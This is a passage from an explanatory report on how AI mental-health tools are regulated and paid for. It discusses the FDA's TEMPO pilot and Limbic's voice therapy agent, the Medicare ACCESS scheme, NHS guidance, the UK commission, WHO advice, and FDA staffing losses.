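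Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, was the first company to join the FDA's digital device pilot, in July 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that three more had joined by 21 August and that two of the four products use generative AI. One of the two is Limbic's therapy service, in which a voice agent holds 20-minute sessions by phone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review the sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over, and that Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents to join.

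The clinic's tool would probably not qualify, because its errors can leave a suicidal patient waiting, which is a serious risk. But Limbic's service includes a detector for suicidal thoughts, so the pilot will produce some evidence about risk tools, though from patients who are less likely than most to need one.

Patients have weaker safeguards than they would in a clinical trial. The FDA may agree not to enforce its rules on authorisation, informed consent and ethics board review, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FDA digital health pilot same FDA enforcement discretion* (2025). Patients who talk to an unauthorised product about depression should at least know that it is unauthorised, whatever the FDA chooses to enforce.

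### Government as rule-maker and buyer

The TEMPO pilot works only alongside ACCESS, a scheme through which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays for technology-supported care. A company can't use the pilot to sell its device outside ACCESS. The FDA and the agency that runs Medicare belong to the same federal department, which therefore both waives the rules for a product and pays for it.

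A buyer can demand data as a condition of payment without waiting for a statute, and can stop paying if the results are bad. But a government that saves money when software replaces clinicians' time has a reason to accept weaker evidence. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that ACCESS pays low rates, almost on the assumption that companies will use new technology to cut costs. Payment for improved symptoms also rewards the average patient's progress, so one missed crisis would barely affect the payment.

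In England the two roles conflict more openly. NHS England tells clinicians not to sort people by risk, while NHS talking-therapy services buy Limbic Access, which tags high-risk patients so that staff can see them sooner. Bringing an appointment forward isn't the same as refusing treatment, but staff could reasonably ask whether to follow the guidance or the tool.

Purchasing contracts may be the best way to set requirements for the scanners schools use, because no regulator checks them before use. A state or a large district could refuse to sign unless the vendor disclosed its miss and false alarm rates, deleted messages on time, and allowed outside testing. Other customers would also benefit from the disclosures.

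### Advice from the UK commission and the WHO

The UK is rewriting its medical device rules with help from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025. Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist who studies the regulation of medical AI, leads the commission, and its members include clinicians, patient representatives and people from technology companies. It asked the public whether current rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe when a product changes after approval, and how to divide responsibility between makers, health services and clinicians. Its recommendations were due in 2026 and will not bind anyone until the government turns them into regulations.

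In its January 2024 guidance on large generative models, the World Health Organization recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models for use in health care. It also recommends that independent auditors check widely used models after release and publish the results by age, race and disability. The WHO wants every health application to meet ethical and human-rights standards, however small the risk, whereas the FDA would scale its demands to the risk. The two approaches are compatible if the duties that apply to every tool are easy to meet. Governments could require disclosure and privacy protections for every risk tool, but trials for only some. The WHO can't enforce its advice, but the advice may matter most in countries without a strong device regulator.

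### Who will read the reports

Almost every instrument here gives the regulator more to do. The regulator has to judge the tests in each change plan and supervise each company in a test scheme. If TEMPO reaches 40 companies and each reports every six months, the FDA will receive 80 reports a year from that one pilot.

The FDA has been losing people who know the subject. David McMullen, who ran its office for psychiatric devices and was due to oversee TEMPO's behavioural health products, left for the brain-implant company Neuralink in late 2025, according to *Breaking News* (2025), a blog's copy of a STAT newsletter. Earlier that year, the health department announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA but said reviewers would keep their jobs. During the government shutdown that autumn, the agency could not accept new device applications that required a fee.

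Staff shortages like these are especially risky for monitoring after sale because their effects are harder to notice. When an agency has too few staff to review products before sale, a queue builds up and companies complain. When nobody reads the monitoring reports, the product stays on the market.
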